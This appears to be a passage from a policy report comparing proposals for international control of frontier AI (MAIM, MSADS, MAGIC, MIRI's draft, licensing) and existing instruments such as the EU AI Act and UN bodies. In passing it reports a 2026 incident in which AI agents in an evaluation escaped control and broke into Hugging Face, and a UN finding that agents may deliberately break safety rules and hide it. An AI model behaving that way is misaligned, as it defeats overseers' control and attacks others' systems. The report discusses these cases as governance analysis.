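Plan A would let the American and Chinese governments destroy each other's data centres. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), posted on an online forum in 2026, would give many countries a similar power, including against the international authority itself. The International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), as the authority is called, would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure sites and develop advanced AI there. If it abused its position, member states could switch off its chips or, as a last resort, bomb them.

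MSADS is one person's proposal. Its author thanks three people for comments, names no institution behind it, and has so far published a 16-page summary of a longer, unfinished report.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal extends an idea that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put forward in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no major power can safely let a rival build superintelligence alone. A rival that kept control of it might develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and one that lost control would endanger everybody. Other states therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. Every state can expect this, which should deter them all from trying to build superintelligence alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

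"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large data centres are hard to defend. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and could cost as much as several hundred billion dollars.

A state would start with espionage, such as hacking developers' phones and reading their messages. It might then secretly interfere with a training run, for example by making chips fail more often. Next, it would launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and then physical attacks on the same targets. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that rivals explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. It also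 recommends remote sites, inspections and jointly controlled off-switches.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford, like Plan A's critic, points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger. Hendrycks's main suggested trigger for MAIM is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this trigger comes very late, and that a country could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. MAIM is also circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to attack but is supposed to get those inspections by threatening to attack. Sabotage might also only delay a project. According to MIRI, even the Stuxnet worm probably damaged just 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

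Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a vague limit can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas a laboratory might automate its research without outsiders knowing. Their answer on delay is better. They want sabotage to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can agree on limits they can check, and do not expect it to prevent superintelligence for ever.

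### What the agency would add

MSADS accepts the logic of deterrence but argues that cheating will become too easy to hide. It estimates that better training methods and better ways of using finished models together increase what a fixed stock of chips can do about tenfold each year. Secret projects will also need fewer people as AI does more of the work, so spies will have less to find.

The author also thinks that even if every country had equally good AI, countries would still compete over how quickly they let it run their factories, ministries and armies, and those that kept people in charge would fall behind. A government that no longer needed its citizens' labour or taxes might treat them worse, as happens in some oil states. The author concludes that an authority has to watch how countries use AI as well as how they build it.

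The IOCCR would track advanced chips from the factory to approved sites. It would begin with existing large data centres and gradually merge them. Like MAGIC, it would have a monopoly on AI research above a compute threshold, which would fall as algorithms improved. It would also control most of the chips that run finished models and monitor all contact between AI systems and the outside world.

The agency itself could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, mainly making AI safe and building defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other threats. As the situation became more stable, members would get back a growing share of the computing power to run the agency's models for approved purposes. Each country's quota could reflect its population and needs, so that today's leading countries did not keep their advantage permanently.

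Such an agency would make deterrence easier by making some violations easier to identify. Under MAIM alone, a government has to guess from intercepted messages how far a rival's research has gone. With the IOCCR, any large AI data centre outside its supervision would be a violation, whatever the owner was doing there. MIRI likewise suggests an earlier trigger, based on chip manufacturing or the concentration of compute, though it would use this to prevent advanced AI development altogether. Inside the agency's sites, as under Plan A, members would still have to judge whether a new training method was dangerous.

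The agency would also become the most powerful AI developer in the world, so states would have to deter it as well as each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects what it calls a "monopoly" strategy, and it counts an international consortium as one version. Its main example of this strategy is an American project in the desert, which rivals could see by satellite and attack. MSADS would deliberately keep the agency's sites vulnerable to attack as a safeguard.

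### Rules from the coal and steel industry

In 1951, six years after the Second World War, France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries agreed to form the European Coal and Steel Community, which put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. MSADS proposes that the IOCCR start with rules similar to the Community's because they allow quick decisions. The Community was also set up quickly. France proposed it in May 1950, the six governments signed the treaty eleven months later, and its institutions were working by August 1952.

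The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), available from CVCE, an online archive of European history, created a High Authority of nine people who decided by majority vote, so five of them could bind companies in all six countries. No country could have more than two members, and members could not take instructions from any government. If coal or steel ran seriously short, national ministers had to agree unanimously on how to share it. If they failed, the High Authority decided how to share it. Disagreement between governments could therefore give the High Authority more power, whereas under the MIRI draft it leaves the executive unable to act.

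Several other institutions could check the High Authority. An assembly of national parliamentarians could dismiss all nine of its members by a two-thirds vote. A court could annul decisions that broke the treaty or abused the Authority's powers, though decisions normally stayed in force during an appeal. Some measures, such as production quotas during a slump, needed the consent of a council of ministers. Consent usually required a majority of the six governments, including at least one whose country produced 20% or more of the Community's coal and steel by value.

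MSADS borrows the strong executive, the check by governments and the parliamentary power of dismissal, but does not say how many votes each country would have. The allocation of votes would determine which countries had a veto. In October 2025 the United States had about 78% of the combined computing power of China and the G7 countries, and China had about 17%, according to figures from Abecassis and colleagues. If the IOCCR applied the 20% rule to shares of that total, the United States could veto anything that needed the council's consent, but China could not.

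The High Authority was also much less dangerous. It could intervene in the coal and steel markets but could not replace the existing businesses, according to CVCE's *The signing of the ECSC Treaty* (1997). The IOCCR would control most of the chips and operate the most advanced AI itself. If it refused to obey a court or a parliament, its members would need some other way to stop it.

### From lost access to missile strikes

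If a member broke the rules, the agency would act first. For a minor violation, it would restrict the member's access to the most advanced models. For a more serious one, it would cut off access to all advanced models, and for the most serious, it would reduce the member's access to computing power in general. Stronger penalties would need more votes.

None of this would stop a state from seizing the chips on its own territory. Other members could then disable the chips with remote off-switches if about 30% of the membership agreed, though the author gives this figure only as an illustration and says it could be above 50%. With 20 members and a 30% rule, any six could act. A threshold this low would prevent a majority from protecting a dangerous project, while still preventing any government from using the switches alone. Oddly, a group too small to win a vote on reducing a violator's computing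 power could still turn that power off.

If the switches failed, any state with the means could attack the data centres, for example with missiles, without asking the agency or the other members. The plan would limit casualties by placing data centres far from cities, but the agency would start with existing sites, some of which may be close to towns.

States could take the last two steps against the agency as well. A large enough minority of members could also stop its research without attacking it, by voting for a pause over the agency's objection. If the threshold for this were also 30%, development could continue only while more than 70% of members allowed it. The plan does not specify what would end a pause, so a minority that distrusted every safety test could postpone the exit indefinitely.

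### Strong enough to enforce, weak enough to stop

An agency that any major state can disable could not easily become a tyrant, but it could not easily punish a major state either. Suppose the IOCCR discovered a secret American project and voted to cut off the United States. The US government could seize the agency's sites on American soil and threaten to destroy the others. The agency could punish a smaller state, such as Belgium, with little fear of retaliation, but smaller states are much less likely to build superintelligence.

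The author replies that enforcement would not depend on the agency alone. If someone captured or intimidated it, the other states would still have their switches and missiles. A member that cheated would have much less computing power than the agency and would lose its share of the benefits, so the author sees no rational reason to cheat. The author admits that concentrated power would remain a danger, but argues that without such an agency, competition would concentrate power in more dangerous forms.

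This answer is convincing for a small country or a poorly equipped secret project, but less so for a nuclear power, because another state would have to risk war to enforce the rules, as under MAIM. And a government might well cheat if it thought a secret project could give it lasting dominance.

A shutdown could even help a country that had cheated. If it had hidden the 1.5% of chips that Plan A's investigators might miss, and the members then destroyed everything at the agency's sites, it would have nearly all the remaining computing power. Members would need to be fairly sure that nobody had a secret stockpile before they used their strongest check on the agency.

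That weapon might also stop working, because the agency is supposed to speed up work on cyber defences and on military technology that favours the defender. If it succeeded, it might be able to protect its own data centres against the attacks meant to keep it in check. The plan does not explain how members would prevent this. The threat would also become harder to believe as economies came to depend on the chips, as with Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction.

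The design is therefore better at stopping AI development than at enforcing any lesser rule on a powerful country. That may be acceptable if the main aim is to prevent a catastrophe. The design is less suited to the everyday supervision the author also wants, which would require powerful governments to accept many small decisions against their interests.

### Founding members and money

Under the plan, France, Britain and the European Union would preferably take the lead, but any willing countries could. The founders might be Europe's largest economies or just the Benelux countries. Canada, Japan and South Korea could join later, and ideally the United States and China would too. The Netherlands would bring some influence over the chip supply through ASML, but an agency without the United States could not control most of the world's frontier computing power.

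To bring in reluctant countries, the plan draws on the essay *Coercive Cooperation*, which argues that strategic pressure can help rivals reach agreements that benefit them all. European governments would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, which developments they would not tolerate, such as AI that automates much of AI research outside a common project. If a country went ahead anyway, the governments would begin with trade restrictions, then use cyberattacks and other sabotage, and strike its data centres only if everything else had failed. France might add land-based missiles to its nuclear forces to make them harder to disable.

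The author argues that a French missile strike on American data centres would not necessarily lead to nuclear retaliation, since Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking it. Russia's restraint is weak evidence of what Washington would do, because Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, while France would be attacking an ally that had not attacked it. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm, and expects France would probably not try it until AI was already doing a substantial part of AI research.

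The plan also does not specify who would pay. The High Authority could raise its own money through a levy of up to 1% on coal and steel production, which CVCE notes made it less dependent on the six governments. A similar levy on AI companies might cover the IOCCR's inspectors and offices, but the IOCCR might also have to buy chips, while the High Authority never had to buy the steelworks. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would cost more than $600 billion, not counting the buildings. The plan does not specify whether the agency would buy the chips, rent them or leave them with their owners under its control. If governments took them without paying, the cost would fall mainly on American companies, and the US government's support matters most to the plan.

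## What adopted international AI instruments can and cannot do

The plans described so far all depend on institutions that do not exist. But governments have negotiated a treaty on AI, set up two United Nations bodies and issued a series of summit declarations, and the European Union has passed a law with large fines. One of these instruments might grow into something that could stop superintelligence, though nobody designed them to do that. How far it would have to grow depends on whether it already lets anyone demand information, inspect a site, forbid a training run, punish a violation or act against a country that has not joined.

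### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and in June 2026 Albania became the 21st signatory, according to the Council of Europe. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU have also signed, but China has not.

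Governments that sign the Council of Europe's AI convention are not bound by it until they also ratify it. Only the EU had done so by October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention enters into force at least three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. If four more governments, including three members, completed ratification at the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, more than two and a half years after it opened for signature.

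Even then, the convention would not cover most of the work that worries MIRI or MacAskill. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. A company could therefore train a dangerous model without breaking any rule that follows from the convention, as long as it did not release the model.

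The convention's exemption for research does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Such tests might include evaluations like OpenAI's in July 2026, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the convention had bound the United States, the US government might have had to take measures against such risks, but it would have chosen them itself. Governments have particular freedom in how they deal with private companies. They can apply the convention's principles to these companies, as Norway says it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine prefers.

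A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, would follow how the convention works in practice. Each government would have to send it a report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference could discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help governments settle disputes amicably, but it could not inspect anything or issue orders. Each government would have to designate independent national bodies to check compliance. It could give its bodies the power to stop a training run, but the convention does not require this.

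The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI mentions a moratorium once, requiring each government to assess whether certain uses of AI call for one. The conference of the convention's parties may exclude a country from its work only if the Council of Europe has expelled that country or broken off relations with it for serious violations of the Council's basic principles. A country that ignored its duties on AI would face no penalty. Any country can also leave on about three months' notice, whereas MIRI's draft requires a year.

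### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI. Governments adopted the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote, which was possible partly because it requires very little of anyone.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, no more than two of them from any one country. They summarise existing research in one report a year and can add shorter briefs. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but is not supposed to tell governments what to do about it. The panel has no right to see a company's models or documents. The UN must provide its support staff from existing resources, though governments, companies and foundations may donate if they do so publicly.

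The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary. If a company began a reckless training run the day after the meeting closed, governments would have to wait nearly a year to discuss it there, and even then the Dialogue could not rule on it. The Dialogue and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both deal only with non-military AI.

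The consensus had ended by the time the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, which it did by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States cast one of the two votes against.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the Dialogue's recurring themes were unequal access to AI, shortages of skills and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. Those are the main concerns of most countries, which have no frontier developers to restrain. The panel had published its first report a few days earlier. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*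 (Moon, 2026) quotes the report's judgement that AI is "neither inherently good nor bad" but needs better safeguards.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was much blunter in September, after studying the Hugging Face incident. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that all three had now come together in a real system. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concludes that the way developers now train agents can leave them with goals nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and cover it up. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not consider that uncertainty reassuring.

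The panel produced this assessment about two months after the incident, which is fast for a UN body. Governments without their own technical staff can now rely on it. An international authority would need this kind of scientific advice. But the panel could not have ordered OpenAI to change its tests, and it had no right under its mandate to question the company's engineers.

The panel and the Dialogue both face a review in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Before that, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments to find "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. At the review, the Assembly can decide whether the two bodies continue, and on what terms. Governments that want a stronger body could use the review to ask for one, and those that dislike the panel could try to weaken or close it.

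### Summit declarations and China's proposal

The AI summits have brought together the governments that matter most, but their declarations create no legal duties. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. That promise comes closer to forbidding a training run than anything in the governments' declarations. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has met them, and nobody can enforce the promise.

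The later summits moved away from catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris declaration of February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year later produced another voluntary text, largely about spreading the benefits of AI. The network of AI safety institutes, which also grew out of these meetings, has no power over developers either.

Governments find it easier to agree on narrower harms. At the 2026 G7 summit in France, governments promised coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. No country expects to gain an advantage from such material, so they lose nothing by agreeing to fight it.

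In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Li presented it as a way to coordinate national rules and share AI with developing countries. The proposal did not include inspectors or a power to stop training runs, so in that form the organisation would be a second forum alongside the UN Dialogue. It could still help a later agreement if it gave China a reason to persuade other countries to join, but it could also leave the United States and China each with a group that the other refuses to join.

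### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to only one region, but unlike the international instruments, it gives an official body the power to act directly against a company. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

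These powers apply to the product rather than the training run. A hundred thousand H100s at half capacity would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two days, so a company that gave notice only after crossing the threshold could be far beyond it by the deadline. The Commission could later keep the finished model out of Europe, but the company would still have it. A developer that trained a model in Texas and used it only for its own research there could probably avoid the Act entirely. This would be a serious gap if the main danger came from AI that speeds up AI research, because a company has good reason to keep such a system to itself.

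The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for national security. An EU document on EU Monitor notes that the convention has a similar exclusion and that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU will apply the convention mainly through the Act, so ratification gave the Commission no new power over frontier developers.

### The missing powers

The following table compares these instruments with what the three families of plan would need.

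| | Demand information | Inspect or test | Forbid a training run | Penalise | Act against a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Reports from governments, once in force | No | No | No | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | No | No | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No | No |
| Summit declarations | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from companies that sell in the EU | Yes, it can test their models | No, but it can keep a model off the EU market | Yes, with fines | Only against foreign companies that sell in the EU |
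| A treaty halt needs | Yes, including the location of chips | Yes, including hidden sites | Yes, everywhere | Yes | Yes |
| A joint monopoly needs | Yes, including the location of chips | Yes, including its own laboratory | Yes, everywhere else | Yes | Yes |
| International licensing needs | Yes, at least from national regulators | Yes, at least of national regulators | Yes, through national regulators | Yes, through trade or chip supplies | Yes, through trade or chip supplies |

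No adopted instrument gives anyone the power to forbid a training run, which all three kinds of plan require. The international instruments grant at most one of the five powers, the right to receive reports, and the convention that grants it is not yet in force. The EU can demand information, test models and impose fines, but these powers depend on companies wanting European customers.

Licensing is the closest of these plans to what already exists. Under Trager and colleagues' design, national regulators would do most of the regulating, and the EU already has a regulator with some of the necessary powers. It would need authority over training as well as sales, and other countries would need similar regulators. A halt or a monopoly would also require a way to find hidden chips, and none of these texts requires governments to count even the chips they know about.

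The UN Security Council could legally do much more. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can issue orders that bind every UN member, impose sanctions and authorise force. It has already used this power to make general rules, as in 2004, when it required all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. If the Council decided that frontier AI threatened international peace, it could order a halt without a new treaty. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a decision, so either the United States or China, the two countries that would have to stop first, could prevent it. The legal power to impose a halt is therefore missing partly because these two countries have not agreed on one.

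### What leaders asked for in September 2026

The Hugging Face incident made AI a leading subject at the United Nations that autumn. On 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted governments to agree on things AI must never do. A week later he wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (Global Issues, 2026).

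World leaders met in New York the following week. On 21 September, the day the scientific panel released its brief, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in adopting a declaration that AI must stay under human control. The next day António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in a farewell address, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for cooperation between countries, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

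Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomes these appeals but wants every country to act at once. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asks governments to license systems before development and again before release, and to make executives criminally liable for serious harm. Governments would also halt the most dangerous work, in particular on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. National governments could do all of this without an international authority. But a country like Norway can only close its market to a foreign developer, whereas the United States can stop most of the leading developers from training models.

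The Sanders bill to ban superintelligence would use that American power. Lawmakers presented it on the day of the Security Council briefing, and it would create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry, according to Barrett. The bill would go further than any adopted instrument, but only within the United States.

The joint call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission came closest to asking for an international authority, because it raised the possibility of an oversight body. The leaders did not create one, and a body that oversees tests would still need the power to act on a bad result.

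### What companies and employees proposed

"Pacing the Frontier," a petition by employees, requests tools for slowing AI development. These tools would help any of the plans, since inspectors cannot enforce a limit they cannot measure. But the petition asks for research and diplomacy, and does not say who would decide when to slow down.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run, and a company with a much stronger new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

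No adopted instrument gives anyone the power to block a training run. Amodei would give that power to a national government, which would avoid years of treaty negotiations. However, if MIRI is right that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, two or three waits under his plan would use up the American lead unless China adopted similar rules. The plan might therefore work for the first few models and then face the competitive pressure that an international agreement is supposed to remove. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected for a different reason. He called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it claims to restrain.

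On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The laboratories would raise these limits over time, but each would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The proposal resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, except that laboratories would agree on the limits instead of governments.

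Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He added that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because this adds abilities that perplexity does not measure. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate. Two leading rivals are thus discussing a shared limit, which is progress, but either could withdraw without breaking any law.

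None of these proposals would create an international authority, and the strongest of them rely on American law. Relying on American law may be realistic while the president rejects international control. A law that let American officials stop a training run would also give the United States something concrete to offer China in later talks.

### From a framework to binding rules

Governments often begin with a framework convention, which states general aims, and later add protocols with specific duties. The best-known success of this approach is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed governments to cooperate on research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set binding cuts in the production of ozone-destroying chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out.

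The Council of Europe's convention could grow in the same way, since its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. But a protocol on frontier training would have to cover the research, defence and national security work that the convention now leaves out. Amending the convention itself would require every party's acceptance, which becomes harder to get with each new member. China did not help to write the convention, so it can join only by invitation, after the convention enters into force and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. If the United States ratified, it could block China from joining, and the treaty would achieve little without China.

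Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, would start at the United Nations instead. Governments would negotiate binding rules only on losing control of the most advanced systems and on the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would apply to models that both used more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and showed abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports and decide everything else for themselves.

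The model is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure could bring down the global system and left most other banks to national rules. The comparison supports a narrow scope, because governments give up less when a rule covers only a few companies, but it is weaker support for a binding treaty. The Basel Committee, which wrote many of those standards, has no legal power over any country, and its members apply them through their own laws. They do so largely because a bank failure in one country can hurt all the others. A government that expects to win the AI race may not feel that shared interest.

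Stauffacher thinks access to AI will decide whether most countries join. He cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the main international AI initiatives. These countries would see a ban on advanced training as an attempt by the leaders in AI to keep others out. In return for accepting limits, they would get help adapting open models, shared regional computing centres, and money for electricity and training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, but many developing countries think the nuclear powers never fully delivered the peaceful technology they promised. Stauffacher therefore wants the money to come early.

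The UN bodies would need new mandates to do what Stauffacher proposes. The scientific panel would review the compute threshold, but its reports must not be prescriptive. Limits on military misuse would be negotiated in the Dialogue, which may discuss only non-military AI. The General Assembly could change both rules in the 2027 review.

Separating civilian from military AI may not be practical. Stauffacher recounts that during fighting in the Gulf in June 2026, attackers hit large commercial data centres because the centres supported one side's military operations. The outages disrupted banks, payments and transport in neighbouring countries outside the war. An inspector allowed to visit only civilian data centres would have to decide whether one that served both a bank and an army counted as civilian.

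### Using existing law and older institutions

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Hongju Koh and Beatrice Walton argue that technology leaders' own warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh, a Yale law professor, was the US State Department's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, and Walton also teaches at Yale.

Koh helped develop one method that does not depend on a new treaty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other lawyers formed the Oxford Process because official negotiations on rules for cyberspace had stalled. They wrote statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations against targets such as hospitals and elections, and more than 100 leading experts signed each one. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* mentions that the group also plans to address AI.

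In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Lawyers could argue that a government breaches this duty if it knows that a company's AI agents are attacking computers abroad and does nothing. The rule already binds the United States and China, without ratification by any parliament. But it is much easier to apply after an attack than to a training run that might lead to one. The court can usually hear a case only if both governments accept its jurisdiction, and it has no inspectors. Expert statements could help negotiators agree on a treaty's terms, but they could not replace the treaty.

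Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) point out in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and argue that it must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

These precedents show that governments can create lasting institutions for dangerous technologies, but the institutions differ greatly in strength. Nuclear inspectors can visit declared sites and report violations to the Security Council. The World Health Organization relies mostly on governments to report outbreaks, and it can recommend a response but not impose one. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the strongest powers on paper, since a member can request a short-notice inspection of almost any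 site in another member's country. However, no government used this procedure in the treaty's first 25 years. An AI authority might likewise receive a strong power that its members were too cautious to use.

It is also unclear how much of the difficulty is technical. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That seems reasonable for companies with publicly known data centres, but less certain for a government that hides its chips, which both MIRI and Koopmanschap and Barten consider the hardest case.

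### Whether weak agreements grow

Supporters of gradual progress can cite the ozone treaties and MIRI's own example of a path to a halt, which begins with a joint declaration and information exchanges. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of government, proposed another staged path. According to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, governments would define red lines, scientists would develop standards for checking them, international forums would endorse the result by 2026, and negotiations could then produce a binding treaty. The 22-country declaration fits the early part of this path, but it came with only three months of 2026 left and without the United States' support for international control.

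Treaties in other fields have a mixed record. The 1992 climate convention led to binding targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States never ratified the protocol, and under the later Paris Agreement each country chooses its own target. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had an inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to create stronger checks, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

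The ozone agreement had advantages that an agreement on AI lacks. Two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, so the danger became visible at the right time. Chemical companies could also develop and sell substitutes for the banned products. A government that hopes to dominate its rivals with superintelligence has no obvious substitute that would satisfy it.

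Others fear that weak agreements use up the will to act. A minister who has signed a declaration can tell voters that the government has dealt with the problem, and officials who spend two years preparing a conference can't spend that time negotiating a treaty. Miotti wants an immediate ban, which would leave little time for a gradual approach.

Norway's record gives some support to both views. It signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened for signature and two years later helped lead the declaration on human control, so the first agreement did not end its interest in further ones. But by October 2026 it still had not ratified the convention, so it evidently found signing a second text easier than ratifying the first.

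The theory that weak agreements reduce political will explains little about the United States, which is the more important case. The United States signed the convention in 2024 under President Biden, then voted against the panel's members and rejected international control under President Trump. The change came from an election and would probably have happened even if the convention and the UN bodies had never existed. Abolishing them now would not make the United States more willing to accept something stronger.

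The slow pace is a better reason for doubt. The Council of Europe's convention will take at least two and a half years to enter into force, although it requires little and exempts the most sensitive work. In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029. If negotiations began in 2027 and moved at the convention's pace, the deal might still be awaiting ratification in 2029.

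Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. This idea was partly tested in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped a company's control and attacked a real target. A UN assessment and a declaration by 22 countries followed within ten weeks, but no binding rule. Perhaps the incident did too little damage, or perhaps no incident would have persuaded the current American government.

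If a worse crisis changed minds in Washington and Beijing, the existing bodies could save some time. The scientific panel could assess what had happened, and the safety institutes would have common methods for testing models. Governments would still have to negotiate the compute limits, the inspectors' access and the penalties, because only the EU's regional law has anything comparable. They could draft those terms before a crisis, as MIRI has tried to do, and any government could formally propose starting that work at the 2027 consultations.

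## The same violation under each plan

Governments that drafted terms before a crisis could choose from very different designs. In the table, "licensing" covers the designs by Trager and colleagues, Belfield, and Scholefield and colleagues. MSADS stands for the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy.

| Plan | What the authority may do | What it may forbid | Threshold | Start and length | Strongest penalty | What ends its task |
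|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Build advanced AI, as the only developer | Larger training runs elsewhere, through members' laws | 10²⁴ FLOP, falling over time | Treaty by late 2024; no end date | Sanctions and loss of chips | Not stated |
| Coalition of democracies | Build AGI, then superintelligence | Large outside runs that could automate AI research | 10²⁷ FLOP | No start date; first terms end five years after AGI or in 2045 | Exclusion from AI-related trade | Not stated |
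| A Narrow Path | Monitor chips and national regulators; run a joint laboratory | Nothing directly; national regulators enforce the bans | 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, or human-level work | National laws first; 20 years | Sanctions on states; dissolution of companies | Nothing; some ban has to continue |
| MIRI draft | Register chips, inspect sites, approve medium-sized runs | Larger runs, and research that makes AI more capable | 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed from 10²² | One or two years after November 2025; perhaps decades | Military strikes by members | Four suggested conditions, outside the articles |
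| Licensing | Audit or monitor national regulators | Little directly; national regulators refuse licences | 10²⁴ FLOP (Trager), 10²⁶ and rising (Belfield), or left to safety institutes (Scholefield) | Six months after a summit (Trager), or undated; no end date | Loss of trade and chips | Nothing |
| Plan A | Audit data centres and raise the permitted level of AI | AI above the permitted level | A capability ceiling that rises | 2029 to about 2040 | Destruction of a rival's data centres | Confidence that AI is aligned |
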